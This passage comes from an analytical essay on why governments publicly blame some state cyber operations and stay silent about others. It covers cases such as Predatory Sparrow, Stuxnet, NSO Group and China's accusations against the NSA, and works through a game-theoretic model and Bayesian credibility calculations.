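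Germany responded more firmly in the same year to Ghostwriter, the operation against its parliamentarians, when it named Russia and demanded an immediate stop. Ghostwriter was still going on, but the Danish-American interception had reportedly ended years earlier, so a demand to stop it would have made less sense. The NSA had also worked with a host country's consent, without necessarily breaking into anyone's network. These differences could justify a milder statement, but they do not obviously justify one that was only conditional. The response to the interception is best described as a public complaint that stopped short of attribution.

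### Predatory Sparrow

Since 2021 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow has claimed a series of destructive attacks in Iran. On 17 June 2025, during Israel's war with Iran, it announced that it had attacked the state-owned Bank Sepah and was deleting the bank's data (Axios' *Pro-Israel hackers claim cyberattack on Iranian bank* (2025)). Customers had trouble with withdrawals and card payments. The group then took more than $90 million from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It meant to make the money unspendable, and sent it to wallets whose addresses spelled out taunts against Iran's rulers (SecurityWeek's *Predatory Sparrow Burns $90 Million on Iranian Crypto Exchange*).

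Predatory Sparrow presents itself as a band of activists. Savastano and Spinelli, two threat analysts, think its technical skill suggests government or military involvement, and they cite a report that American defence sources had tied it to Israel. A Wall Street Journal article, reposted by the blog dusiznies (2025), cited Israeli officials as saying that "Israeli authorities" and Predatory Sparrow had both targeted Iranian financial organisations. That wording leaves open whether one controls the other.

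No Western government appears to have officially blamed Israel for these attacks. The FBI took two days to name North Korea for the Binance theft of October 2026, but it was helping other exchanges block the stolen money, and after the Nobitex attack there was no money to block. The Nobitex attack also took place during an open war and hit an exchange that, according to the Wall Street Journal, Iranians used to get around American sanctions.

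It is also unclear what Western governments know. American officials have talked anonymously about a link, which is some evidence that Washington has made a private attribution, but nobody has published an assessment or a leaked document of the kind that exists for Belgacom. Predatory Sparrow is therefore a plausible but unproven case of exempting an ally.

### The operation that Google stopped

In 2020 hackers set up websites that led visitors to two servers hosting attacks on Android, Windows and Apple devices. Over nine months they used 11 powerful vulnerabilities, some of them unknown to the software makers. Google's security teams found the flaws and published their findings, which ended the operation (*Google shutting down an active counterterrorism operation (2020)*, a summary by NATO's cyber defence centre, CCDCOE).

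In March 2021 MIT Technology Review revealed that the hackers worked for a Western government and were running a live counter-terrorism operation. Google had published neither fact, and the magazine did not identify the country. Google's Project Zero team does not formally attribute hacking to anyone. But the company's Threat Analysis Group, which also worked on the case, does make attributions, according to a passage from the magazine quoted in Pixel Envy's *When Google Burned a U.S.-Allied Counterterrorism Operation*.

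Google shut down an ally's counterterrorism operation, and some of its own staff objected. The company reasoned that someone else would eventually exploit the flaws the operation used, so the right choice was always to fix them, as quoted in *Google’s top security teams unilaterally shut down a counterterrorism operation* (corbet, 2021).

Google was selective only in whom it named. BGR notes that some researchers readily point to China, North Korea or Russia when American rivals are behind a newly discovered campaign. A company can defend its customers against everyone equally and still publish a lopsided list of culprits. Databases that draw on company reports would record no Western state for this operation, although someone at Google apparently knew which one was responsible.

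### Blacklisting NSO Group without accusing Israel

In November 2021 the American government penalised two companies from a friendly country, Israel's NSO Group and Candiru. The Commerce Department added them to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, along with one firm each from Russia and Singapore. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), the Israeli firms had developed spyware and supplied it to foreign governments.

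This counts against any claim that the United States never speaks about misconduct connected to an ally. The US government named the firms, gave a reason and penalized them. But it did not accuse the Israeli state, although Israeli companies need their government's permission to export such spyware. It also did not publicly attribute particular hacks to the governments that had bought and used the spyware. In the usual terms of attribution, those governments are the attackers, and NSO is closer to an arms dealer.

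Israel's responsibility is debatable, since licensing an export is very different from ordering an attack. The customers are more directly responsible. Independent researchers such as Citizen Lab have named governments that use commercial spyware, so difficulty in identifying them does not fully explain the omission.

NSO has been trying to get off the list. In November 2025, while completing its sale to American investors, it appointed David Friedman, a former American ambassador to Israel, as its chairman (Kabri, *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group*). Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*, was still describing its lobbying campaign in March 2026. Other spyware sellers have already had some success. The Treasury has lifted sanctions on three people linked to the maker of Predator, another spyware product, which removes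 the penalty but does not retract the original accusation (The Record, *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*).

### When Washington acknowledges its own operations

The United States sometimes openly acknowledges its cyber operations. Asked about the war in Ukraine in June 2022, General Paul Nakasone, head of US Cyber Command, told Sky News that the United States had carried out operations "across the full spectrum", including offensive ones. According to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium*, a series from the US military academy at West Point, he described the operations as lawful and approved by civilian authorities but gave no details.

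The White House did not disown the remark. Its press secretary said that such activity would not breach the policy of avoiding direct conflict with Russia (Tech Newsday's *White House Claims Cyber Activities Not Against Russia Policy* (2022)). Nakasone largely repeated the remark the following month, but exactly what he was acknowledging is unclear. Many people took "offensive" to mean attacks that disrupt or destroy, and the journalist Kim Zetter asks in Zero Day's *What It Means that the U.S. Is Conducting Offensive Cyber Operations* whether they misread him.

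The remarks about Venezuela were more dramatic but not much clearer. On 3 January 2026, American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas while much of the city was dark. Donald Trump attributed the blackout to "a certain expertise" that the Americans had. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies had been "layering different effects" to open a path for the force. Cyber Command later told reporters it was "proud to support" the operation, according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026).

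American officials acknowledged that their cyber forces took part in the Caracas raid, but did not say what those forces did or claim that a cyberattack had cut the power. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, notes that Cyber Command could have supplied reconnaissance, disruption or both. Brumfield (2026) reports in *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* that photographs and videos from the city also show serious physical damage to at least three substations. Venezuela's state power company said attackers had knocked out substations as part of a planned manoeuvre to kidnap the president.

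A government that admits to an operation can still be selective in its accusations. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included cutting power in Ukraine. If American hackers did help black out Caracas, Trump was boasting of something his own country prosecutes, though the two cases may differ legally. His openness does make the comparison easier for outsiders, who know without a leak that the United States was involved, whereas they still rely on anonymous officials for Stuxnet.

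### Rivals that governments chose not to confront

Western governments have also avoided publicly blaming adversaries. In 2015, the Office of Personnel Management discovered that hackers had stolen the personal data of more than 22 million Americans. Leading members of Congress repeatedly blamed China, but Defense One notes that the government itself never did so in a formal statement.

Salt Typhoon is a long Chinese-linked hacking campaign that broke into American telecoms companies and others around the world. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the United States had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over it. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the plan had been "put on hold" to protect improving relations with Beijing (Firstpost's *US halts plans to sanction China's spy agency*). Officials feared for a trade framework the two countries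 had agreed in October, according to Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025).

The report rests on unnamed sources. Reuters said in *US halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce* that it could not immediately verify the report, and the Treasury declined to comment. If the report is accurate, Washington spared China a penalty but not an accusation, because the FBI and CISA had already publicly tied the intrusions to China in November 2024. Sanctions on the ministry would also have been an attribution, and a more specific one, because they would have named the agency in charge.

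A few months earlier, at a UN meeting on cybersecurity in early 2025, the American representative Liesyl Franz named China and Iran as threats but did not mention Russia. James Lewis, a veteran of American cyber policy, called this "incomprehensible" (Digital Watch's *US reassessment of Russian cyber threat signals strategic shift in cyber geopolitics*, which draws on The Guardian). Red Sky Alliance collected other reports from about the same time that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had paused offensive cyber operations against Russia and that CISA staff had been told to overlook Russian hacking. CISA publicly denied any change in its posture.

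Leaving Russia out of one speech is weak evidence of a policy, though it was unlikely to be an oversight, since the United States had accused Russia dozens of times. The alliance still criticized Russia publicly. In July 2025 NATO, which includes the United States, condemned Russian cyberattacks on its allies, and Britain imposed sanctions on Russian military intelligence (Priyandita and Hogeveen 2025, *Australia and partners need a new and imaginative agenda*). By March 2026 the FBI was again issuing alerts about Russian intelligence services.

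The security company Palo Alto Networks had a more immediate reason for caution when it removed China from its report on a global espionage campaign. In January 2026, shortly before it published the report, news broke that Chinese authorities had banned software from about 15 American and Israeli security companies, including Palo Alto. The published report called the hackers only "TGR-STA-1030", and the two people who described the change to Reuters linked it to the ban, according to Insurance Journal. *If we can't name China's cyberattacks, we lose trust in ourselves*, a commentary in the Australian policy journal The Strategist, criticised the company's silence and argued that Western industry had become too dependent on China to confront it.

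In May 2026 Palo Alto disclosed that hackers had exploited a flaw in its firewalls, and again it named no country. SecurityWeek thought the evidence pointed to China, in *Palo Alto Zero-Day Exploited in Campaign Bearing Hallmarks of Chinese State Hacking*. This time no source has described a draft that identified the culprit, so the company may have been unsure who was responsible.

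## Why governments name some operations and stay silent about others

Governments seldom explain why they stay silent about a cyber operation, and their motives may differ. A government that relies on intelligence shared by its allies has reason not to accuse them, while one that fears losing trade has reason not to accuse any large trading partner, including a rival. Looking at who escapes blame, and at what eventually makes a government speak up, can therefore help identify its motive.

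### Four ways to respond

*Why Do Governments Reveal Cyber Intrusions?* (Baram, 2021) describes four ways a government can respond to an intrusion. It can hide the intrusion completely, which avoids pressure to retaliate and lets it watch the intruder at work. If the damage is already visible, it can admit the damage but blame something else, such as a technical fault. It can disclose the attack without naming the attacker. Or it can name the attacker, which lets it call the conduct unacceptable and ask allies for support.

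In July 2018, Singapore announced that hackers had stolen the medical records of 1.5 million people, including the prime minister, but it did not name the attacker. David Koh, the head of its cybersecurity agency, ruled out casual hackers and criminal gangs but cited "operational security reasons" for saying no more. Baram suggests that Singapore wanted to protect either its intelligence sources or its trade with China, which some experts suspected of the attack. No public evidence settles which explanation is right. Security is a legitimate reason for silence, but outsiders can rarely check whether it is the real one.

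Governments have less choice about whether to disclose an operation once someone else has reported it. When Germany blamed Russia for Ghostwriter in September 2021, the American security company FireEye had already reported that the group was targeting German politicians, so the government could no longer hide the operation. Western companies rarely expose Western operations, so governments can probably conceal an ally's intrusion for longer than a rival's.

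### The Blame Game

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model of the victim's decision, called the Blame Game. Player A decides whether to attack player B. If A attacks, A gains *G* and B loses *L*. B then decides whether to blame A publicly. The model leaves out false accusations, so B never blames a player it knows to be innocent.

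The players may not know everything about each other. Blame hurts A only if A is vulnerable, perhaps because B can strike back or because exposure would come at a bad diplomatic moment. If B is knowledgeable, it knows whether A is vulnerable. Otherwise, it relies on *v*, its estimate of the probability that A is vulnerable. A has only an estimate, *k*, of the probability that B is knowledgeable.

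After an attack, the choice has these further consequences:

| | B blames A | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A is vulnerable | B gains *g* and A loses *l* | B pays *N* if knowledgeable, *n* if not |
| A is not vulnerable | B pays *c* if knowledgeable, *C* if not | B pays *N* if knowledgeable, *n* if not |

Silence harms B mostly by angering the public. This harm is at least as large when B knows who attacked (*N*) as when it does not (*n*), because people forgive a government more readily if it does not know. A failed accusation can make B look weak, provoke retaliation and reveal how much B can trace. This harm is at least as large when B has little evidence (*C*) as when it has more (*c*), because an accusation with little evidence does more damage to B's reputation.

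A knowledgeable victim always blames a vulnerable attacker, since it would rather gain *g* than suffer the public's anger at its silence, *N*. If the attacker is not vulnerable, an accusation achieves nothing and harms the victim by *c*, so the victim makes one only when *N* is greater than *c*. A victim can therefore know exactly who attacked it and still rationally say nothing.

A less informed victim has to gamble. On average, blaming earns it *vg* − (1 − *v*)*C*, while silence costs it *n*, so it should blame when

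*v* > (*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*)

If *g* is 4, *C* is 6 and *n* is 1, the victim should make the accusation when it thinks the attacker is more than 50% likely to be vulnerable. If the loss from a failed accusation, *C*, is 12 instead of 6, the threshold rises to 69%. If public anger raises *n* from 1 to 5 and *C* stays at 6, the threshold falls to 10%.

An attacker that is not vulnerable should always attack. A vulnerable attacker that expects blame should attack only if *G* is greater than *l*. If the victim would blame it only with full knowledge, a vulnerable attacker should attack when *k* is less than *G*/*l*. Edwards and colleagues conclude that better attribution rarely deters attacks by itself, because the attacker must also have something to lose.

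The model offers an explanation for several real silences. Syria did not immediately blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility that Syria was building, and Japan did not directly accuse China of cutting off rare earth exports to force the release of a detained captain. Neither victim had a good way to respond. Iran's initial reluctance to blame anyone for Stuxnet would make sense if it thought the attackers were not vulnerable. After the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee, by contrast, public pressure grew until the United States blamed Russia, although President Obama doubted that shaming would work.

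These explanations are plausible, but nobody measured *N* or *c* in any of these cases, and a large enough *c* can explain almost any silence. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers would struggle to estimate the values.

The model also fits allies poorly. Britain was arguably vulnerable to blame for hacking Belgacom, since a formal accusation by a fellow EU member would have embarrassed it. The model therefore predicts that Belgium would have blamed Britain if it knew Britain was responsible, but the Belgian government did not. The model rules out silence in such a case because it assumes that *g* is never negative. Between allies, *g* can be negative, because the victim may lose something by harming a partner it relies on. Even a fully informed victim then stays silent if the harm to itself exceeds *N*. A third country that has not suffered the attack has even less reason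 to speak, because its own public is unlikely to demand it.

### Intelligence partners, sources and methods

Friendly intelligence services share information on the condition that the recipient will not publish it without permission. A government that embarrasses its supplier may receive less intelligence. If this risk drives selectivity, countries that depend heavily on a partner's intelligence should avoid naming that partner and mostly name the states that the partner names. Denmark's silence about American interception fits this pattern, although Denmark had also taken part, which could also explain its silence. But countries that share intelligence usually share enemies and military commitments too, so the effect of depending on a partner's intelligence is hard to isolate.

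A government may stay silent about a rival's or an ally's operation to protect a secret source. This reason may be stronger for allies, because revealing how it learned of an ally's operation might mean admitting that it spies on that ally. The motive should weaken once the evidence is public. It could explain why Belgium said little about Belgacom in the summer of 2013, but not why it made no formal accusation after newspapers published GCHQ's documents.

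Governments may also avoid condemning methods that they want to keep using. Edwards and colleagues describe a related worry that the United States may hesitate to retaliate in kind against Chinese industrial spying because it calls economic espionage illegitimate. A government that follows this reasoning would stay quiet about the methods it uses, whoever is responsible, and condemn those it does not use. American behaviour in 2014 and 2015 fits this pattern well. The United States charged Chinese officers with commercial spying, but never formally blamed China for taking federal personnel records, which any spy agency would want.

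More recent behaviour fits less well. In August 2026, the US Department of Justice said in *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms Operated and Used by China State-Sponsored* (2026) that a Chinese state-sponsored group had targeted NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate, among others. Spying on a foreign legislature is ordinary espionage, and the NSA reportedly eavesdropped on the leaders of allied countries. The same hackers also allegedly targeted hospitals and power companies, which gives the US government a separate reason to object. But it still listed the Senate among the victims, so it does not seem to have worried much about the precedent.

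### Retaliation and trade

If governments fear retaliation, they should avoid naming powerful countries, friends or rivals, and name weak ones more readily. Singapore's silence about who stole its medical records may be an example, and people close to Palo Alto Networks said the company removed China from its report for this reason. The United States also reportedly held off on sanctions over Salt Typhoon because it was worried about a trade truce with China. It readily names North Korea, which has little trade to withhold.

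Trade seems to explain particular omissions, or mild responses, better than it explains the overall list of who gets named. Western governments often accuse China despite its economic power, and Lee found no systematic link between American relations with an accused state and the timing of accusations. Trade also explains little about why governments hold back from accusing some allies. Germany had no obvious reason to fear Danish retaliation when it stopped short of accusing Denmark of helping the NSA.

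### Domestic politics and alignment in the Western Balkans

A government may name an attacker because voters demand it, or keep quiet because voters like the country responsible. If domestic politics matters, accusations should vary with publicity and party advantage as well as evidence. *Public Attribution of Cyber Intrusions by Small States* (Bogićević, 2026) examines this by comparing how Albania, Montenegro and Serbia responded publicly to major cyberattacks in 2022 and 2023.

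Albania blamed Iran for a July 2022 cyberattack on its government services and cut diplomatic relations that September, the first time a state had done so because of a cyberattack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre investigated and the British government condemned Iran, while the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. The attacks continued anyway, hitting banks and border records.

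Montenegro's government gave conflicting accounts of an attack in August 2022 that shut down services at the parliament, the courts and public companies. The National Security Agency openly accused Russia, but Prime Minister Dritan Abazović called the intelligence reports "politically motivated and premature" and insisted that the attackers wanted money. His government faced a vote of no confidence that same month. American and French experts joined the investigation, but Montenegrin officials said the final technical reports, which arrived in early 2023, were inconclusive. The government never formally named a culprit.

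Serbia named nobody after cyberattacks on its land registry and its state power company. The country is militarily neutral and has refused to impose sanctions on Russia. In a February 2023 poll, 42% of Serbians wanted Russia as their country's main foreign policy partner, compared with 26% for the EU. Bogićević thinks Serbian leaders kept quiet partly to avoid a quarrel with Russia and partly to avoid annoying their own supporters.

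Bogićević concludes that international alignment and domestic politics explain the three responses better than technical certainty does. The comparison supports this only in part, because the evidence also differed between the cases. American agencies tied the hackers who attacked Albania directly to the Iranian state. The suspects in Montenegro were a ransomware gang, which the same agencies class as criminal. The suspects in the attack on Serbia's power company were a group linked to another such gang. A government that followed only the evidence might also have named Iran and stayed quiet in the other two cases.

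The best evidence for the role of politics comes from Montenegro, where the prime minister and the security agency publicly drew opposite conclusions about the same attack. Serbia's motives are harder to establish because senior officials made no public statements about the attacks. Bogićević, who works at Serbia's University of Defence, infers them from the country's foreign policy and public opinion.

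The study is also relevant to shared intelligence. Albania and Montenegro both received help from larger NATO members. If one of those members had been the intruder, the victim would have been asking the intruder or its close allies to investigate.

### Security companies and their home governments

A security company needs customers, and often needs contracts and goodwill from its home government. These incentives should make companies everywhere reluctant to expose their home state and its allies, or to name a rival state where they do business, as Palo Alto's treatment of China suggests. The earlier findings on Western companies fit this pattern. China is a useful comparison because the state has more control over what companies publish.

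In a February 2024 review, the American security company SentinelOne found that China's leading security companies had not independently attributed any hack inside China to an American group between the first reports of American involvement in Stuxnet and the summer of 2021. SentinelOne thinks the reason was policy rather than a lack of skill, and that the companies had probably been writing such reports and withholding them since at least 2016.

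The policy changed after the United States, Britain and the EU jointly condemned China in July 2021 over attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers. Chinese companies and agencies began releasing reports alongside English-language coverage in state media. According to SentinelOne, the state-run Global Times mentioned the NSA twice in 2021, neither time in a story about hacking, and 24 times in connection with hacking in 2022. SentinelOne competes with some of these companies, so it is not a neutral judge, but the size and timing of the change suggest that Chinese companies had kept quiet even about a rival state's hacking until their government wanted publicity.

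*In Defense of Stuxnet* (Lewis, 2012) suggests that Russia might have exploited the discovery of Flame, a spying program found in Iran, to influence coming negotiations. Lewis had no direct evidence and presented this as a hypothesis. The Russian company Kaspersky had exposed Flame after a request from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that Russia wanted to have more power over the internet. The ITU issued a global warning about Flame but none about Simurgh, malware that researchers believed was aimed at Iranian and Syrian dissidents.

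### Lewis's defence of Stuxnet

Lewis mainly argues that Stuxnet was nothing very new and did not make attacks on the United States more likely. But he also defends its target and purpose, and says that Western services behave differently from Russian and Chinese ones. If those differences are real, a government can condemn Russian and Chinese operations and say nothing about Stuxnet without being selective, because the acts are different. Some of the claims behind this defence are stronger than others.

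Stuxnet's target was a nuclear programme that Lewis describes as illicit, run by a government that threatened Israel and had used violence against Americans. That distinguishes Stuxnet from operations that steal a company's designs or cut off civilians' electricity. The United States was not alone in objecting to Iran's programme, since the UN Security Council had ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in 2006. But the Council imposed sanctions and did not authorise sabotage.

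Lewis credits Stuxnet's designers with avoiding collateral damage. The worm infected many systems around the world but damaged only one, in Iran, and killed nobody. That is a good record for a destructive weapon, but it is weaker evidence of control, because the worm was never supposed to leave Natanz and companies in other countries had to remove it from their machines.

Lewis thinks the alternatives, which included air strikes and sabotage teams, would have carried more risk of death and escalation. This is persuasive if a strike was otherwise likely. But Lewis is wrong to claim that the United States has never used covert force against a democracy or a country that posed no threat to peace. The CIA helped overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. A defence based on good purposes depends on other countries trusting the attacker's judgement of who is dangerous,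 and Iran has particular reason to distrust it.

Lewis contrasts Western services with Russia and China, which he says rely on private hackers for financial crime and industrial espionage. A US accusation in August 2026 supports his claim about China. The FBI's Brett Leatherman said that the company employing the accused group sold stolen data and hacking services to Chinese military and intelligence agencies (Greig, 2026, *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve, DOJ*).

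The contrast is less clear than it was in 2012. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) notes that the Trump administration decided in August 2026 to recruit private-sector hackers to attack cybercriminals. Attacking criminals is very different from robbing foreign companies, but the United States can no longer object to the use of private hackers, only to what they do.

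Lewis says the United States does not engage in industrial espionage, but Chinese accusers disagree. *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks*, a Global Times article (Feng, 2026), quotes an unnamed expert who described an American group called NightEagle that steals from Chinese semiconductor, quantum and AI organisations. Even if this is true, it would not refute Lewis. The United States distinguishes between stealing secrets to pass to a country's own companies and stealing them for national security, and the article contains no evidence of how the secrets were used.

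In *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, accuses China of playing by "a different set of rules", partly because China requires civilian researchers to report software flaws to the government before the public learns of them. That requirement is a real difference, but keeping flaws secret for later attacks is not unique to China, since Stuxnet also used unknown flaws.

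Lewis makes a reasonable case that Stuxnet was less objectionable than industrial theft or an attack on civilian services. His argument does not cover spying on allies, as in the Belgacom operation and the interception of allied leaders' communications. Lewis thinks no nation will give up espionage, and he describes Flame as one of many espionage programs. If Western governments applied that view evenly, they would have to drop many of their accusations against Russia and China, or at least explain why those operations were worse than their own.

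His argument for the sabotage is also stronger than his argument for keeping silent about it. The United States has never openly argued that the sabotage was justified, so other governments have no stated rule to apply to later cases, including American ones.

### China's evidence against the NSA

In September 2022 a Chinese state agency, the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC), blamed the NSA for hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and defence research. Lina Lau, a security researcher in Australia, later reviewed the Chinese reports. According to SecurityWeek's *How China Pinned University Cyberattacks on NSA Hackers*, investigators observed that the hackers worked on weekdays but not on American public holidays, and used American English keyboards. One hacker forgot to change a setting in a script, and the resulting error message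 revealed a directory name that the investigators linked to Tailored Access Operations, an NSA hacking unit.

They also found 41 types of malware and other tools. About 23 were roughly 97% similar to NSA tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked years earlier. Western investigators use similar clues, but leaked tools are weak evidence because anyone can reuse them. Some researchers doubted the accusation for this reason, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Northwestern Polytechnical University*. Lau noted that no independent source had verified the accusation.

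Xinhua's *China discloses more evidence of cyber attacks by US security agency* (2022) reported that Chinese investigators said they had technical support from "a number of European and Southeast Asian countries". Naming those countries would have let outsiders ask them for confirmation. A year later, CVERC claimed to have identified the NSA staff responsible for the cyberattack on a Chinese university (CGTN's *NSA-affiliated staff behind Chinese university cyberattack identified* (2023)).

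The evidence about the 2025 Asian Winter Games in Harbin is thinner. CVERC counted more than 270,000 cyberattacks from abroad on the Games' information systems. The Chinese security company 360 told the Global Times that its tracing had found clues pointing to the NSA's Tailored Access Operations and particular people. CVERC's count covers attacks from all foreign sources, so it does not strengthen the case against the NSA.

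China published much more in October 2025, when it accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. The Ministry of State Security said it had evidence but included none in its announcement, as the Associated Press noted in a story carried by Fortune (2025). But on the same day, China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, published a technical account, which appears in Huanqiu's *铁证如山!美方网攻我国授时中心过程公布*.

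CNCERT's account begins in March 2022, when the hackers started spying on the phones of more than ten employees. That September they took login details from a network administrator's phone. Between April and August 2023 they used those details to log in to an office computer more than 80 times and explore the network. They later installed tools to keep their access, carry traffic through encrypted tunnels and steal data. CNCERT counted 42 tools and components, and published addresses of servers it thinks the hackers used to control the tools.

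CNCERT's account answers part of SentinelOne's complaint, made 20 months earlier, that China had never published the technical detail analysts expect, because it includes server addresses that outsiders can compare with their own records. The weakest part is still the link to the NSA, which relies heavily on similarities to DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking platform that the Shadow Brokers had leaked. CNCERT does not explain how it ruled out an imitator.

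### Russia and the hacked iPhones

CNCERT also attributed the phone hacking to "Operation Triangulation", which connects its case to the accusation that Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) made against the NSA in June 2023. The FSB published almost no technical evidence. It claimed that Apple had cooperated in the hacking of iPhones, which Apple denied.

Kaspersky published its own findings on the same day. It had discovered infected iPhones among its staff and named the campaign Operation Triangulation. The attack arrived in an invisible message and worked without the user touching anything. Kaspersky later described the flaws it exploited in detail, and Apple fixed them. Kaspersky did not attribute the campaign to any government.

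Russia's FSB blamed the NSA for the campaign with little evidence, and the Russian company that published good evidence didn't say who was responsible. CNCERT then treated the campaign as an established NSA operation. If the FSB was wrong, China's account of how the hackers got into the Time Service Center would be wrong about the culprit too. The investigators who traced the Binance theft took a similar risk when they relied on the earlier attribution of the Bybit theft.

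### The exchange of August 2026

On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had seized internet domains used by two Chinese hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable devices, such as home routers and security cameras, and infected them. QTRouter sent the hackers' traffic through the infected devices to hide its origin. The Justice Department named the group behind the platforms as QTFY and its employer as the Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology Company.

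The accusation came with an FBI affidavit, and a court had authorised the seizures. According to Greig, the affidavit names the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army as the platforms' main users. Investigators traced internet addresses from a 2019 attack on NASA to locations and email accounts in China. Uren adds that the FBI and NSA published a joint technical advisory and that Lumen, an American telecoms company, had been tracking the network for a year. Some important details are missing, including which senators or committees the hackers attacked.

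The next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said the American statement "lacks evidence" and accused the United States of double standards. He also said Washington had never responded to the accusation about the Time Service Center. The American evidence plainly exists, though readers may doubt it. Lin's complaint about American silence is stronger, since the United States expects China to answer accusations that are often no better documented than CNCERT's.

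An unnamed expert in Feng's article also described a second American group, UTG-Q-020, which had allegedly reached Chinese government offices by first hacking their contractors. Neither this claim nor the one about NightEagle came with evidence comparable to the FBI's affidavit or CNCERT's technical account.

China's response depends on who accuses it. In *China's attribution strategy has changed; it's time for us to catch up*, Weber (2025) finds that when Japan, Taiwan or Germany accuses China alone, China usually just denies or ignores the charge. When they join the United States in an accusation, China launches a campaign of counter-accusations. Weber suggests that China hopes to damage its accusers' credibility by pointing to America's own hacking. A case in July 2026 fits the pattern. After the United States and Paraguay linked an intrusion into Paraguayan government systems to China,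 Lin accused the United States of "systemic global cyber attacks" and urged other countries not to be its accomplices (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. using "cybersecurity" to smear China* (2026)).

China's counter-accusations therefore depend partly on who has accused it. This is a political choice, like an American administration's decision to delay sanctions for a trade deal, but the charges may still be true.

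### Whether China and Russia name their partners

Neither China nor Russia appears to have officially accused a close partner of a cyber operation. Both aim their best-known accusations at the United States. In 2021, the Global Times also reported on hacking from India, a rival of China.

Chinese companies have a little more freedom. Antiy's *Analysis of Suspected Lazarus Organization's Attack Activities Against South Korea* examines a group that the United States links to North Korea, one of China's few allies. However, the report comes from a private company and concerns attacks on a third country. The company 360 says it has identified 60 foreign hacking groups, but it did not tell the Global Times how many came from friendly states.

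So exempting allies does not look like a uniquely Western habit. The evidence for China and Russia is weaker than for Western governments, because it is not clear what the two countries know about their partners' operations. Stuxnet and Belgacom became public through leaks, newspapers and, in Belgium, prosecutors. Chinese and Russian officials face greater risks if they talk to reporters, and courts in both countries are less likely to investigate an ally against the government's wishes. A Chinese or Russian equivalent of Belgacom could easily have happened without anyone outside those governments hearing of it.

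## Whether selective accusers are still believed

Critics of selective attribution often argue that it costs the accuser its credibility. If the United States names Russia and China but says nothing about Britain or Israel, the argument goes, fewer people will believe it about Russia and China. For this to happen, four things have to be true:

1. Audiences notice whom the accuser leaves out.
2. They conclude that politics decides whom it names.
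3. They therefore give less weight to the accusations it does make.
4. Accusations that carry less weight achieve less.

Disbelieving an accusation because its motive is political is hard to justify. If a prosecutor charges only political opponents who are guilty, the selection is unfair, but it gives a jury no reason to acquit.

### What an accusation and a silence are worth

An invented example shows where selectivity does its damage. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival of the accusing government carried out an attack. The observer also knows the government's habits. It accuses a guilty suspect 80% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the observer's belief after an accusation:

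(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 77%

If the government says nothing, the same rule puts the probability of guilt at (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 9%, down from 30%. Silence is therefore good evidence of innocence when the government usually accuses the guilty.

Now suppose the observer learns that this government never accuses its allies. An accusation against the rival still raises belief to 77%, because that calculation doesn't depend on how the government treats its allies. But the government's silence about an ally is no longer evidence. An observer who starts with a 30% suspicion of the ally stays at 30%, since the government would have kept quiet either way.

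A government that sometimes spares a rival does not necessarily weaken its other accusations either. If it publishes only half its findings, and correct and mistaken findings are equally likely to be held back, it accuses the guilty 40% of the time and the innocent 5% of the time. The ratio is still eight to one, and an accusation still raises belief to 77%.

An accusation is less convincing if selectivity makes the observer suspect the government of making false charges. If the observer now thinks the government accuses innocent rivals 40% of the time, an accusation raises the observer's belief that the charge is true to only 46%.

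| The government's habit | Accuses the guilty | Accuses the innocent | Belief after an accusation | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| Publishes half its findings | 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |
| Never accuses allies (suspect is an ally) | 0% | 0% | none made | 30% |
| Ready to accuse falsely | 80% | 40% | 46% | 13% |

How much partiality should reduce a government's credibility depends on how strongly it indicates dishonesty. Suppose the observer thinks that four governments in five are careful, with the 10% rate of false accusations, and one in five is reckless, with the 40% rate. An accusation from a government of unknown type then raises belief to 68%. Suppose also that every reckless government exempts its allies. If only one careful government in five does the same, an observer who discovers an exemption should think the government is more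 likely reckless than careful, and its accusations raise belief to only 56%. If nine careful governments in ten do the same, an accusation still raises belief to 67% after the observer discovers the exemption.

Western governments, China and Russia all seem to avoid accusing friendly governments. Because nearly every government does this, selectivity is probably a poor way to tell which ones lie. Audiences may not reason this way, though, and may stop listening to an accuser they consider a hypocrite.

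### What doubters objected to over Sony

If selectivity makes people less likely to believe accusers, some doubters should cite it as a reason. The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures is a good test case because many knowledgeable people rejected the American government's account of it.

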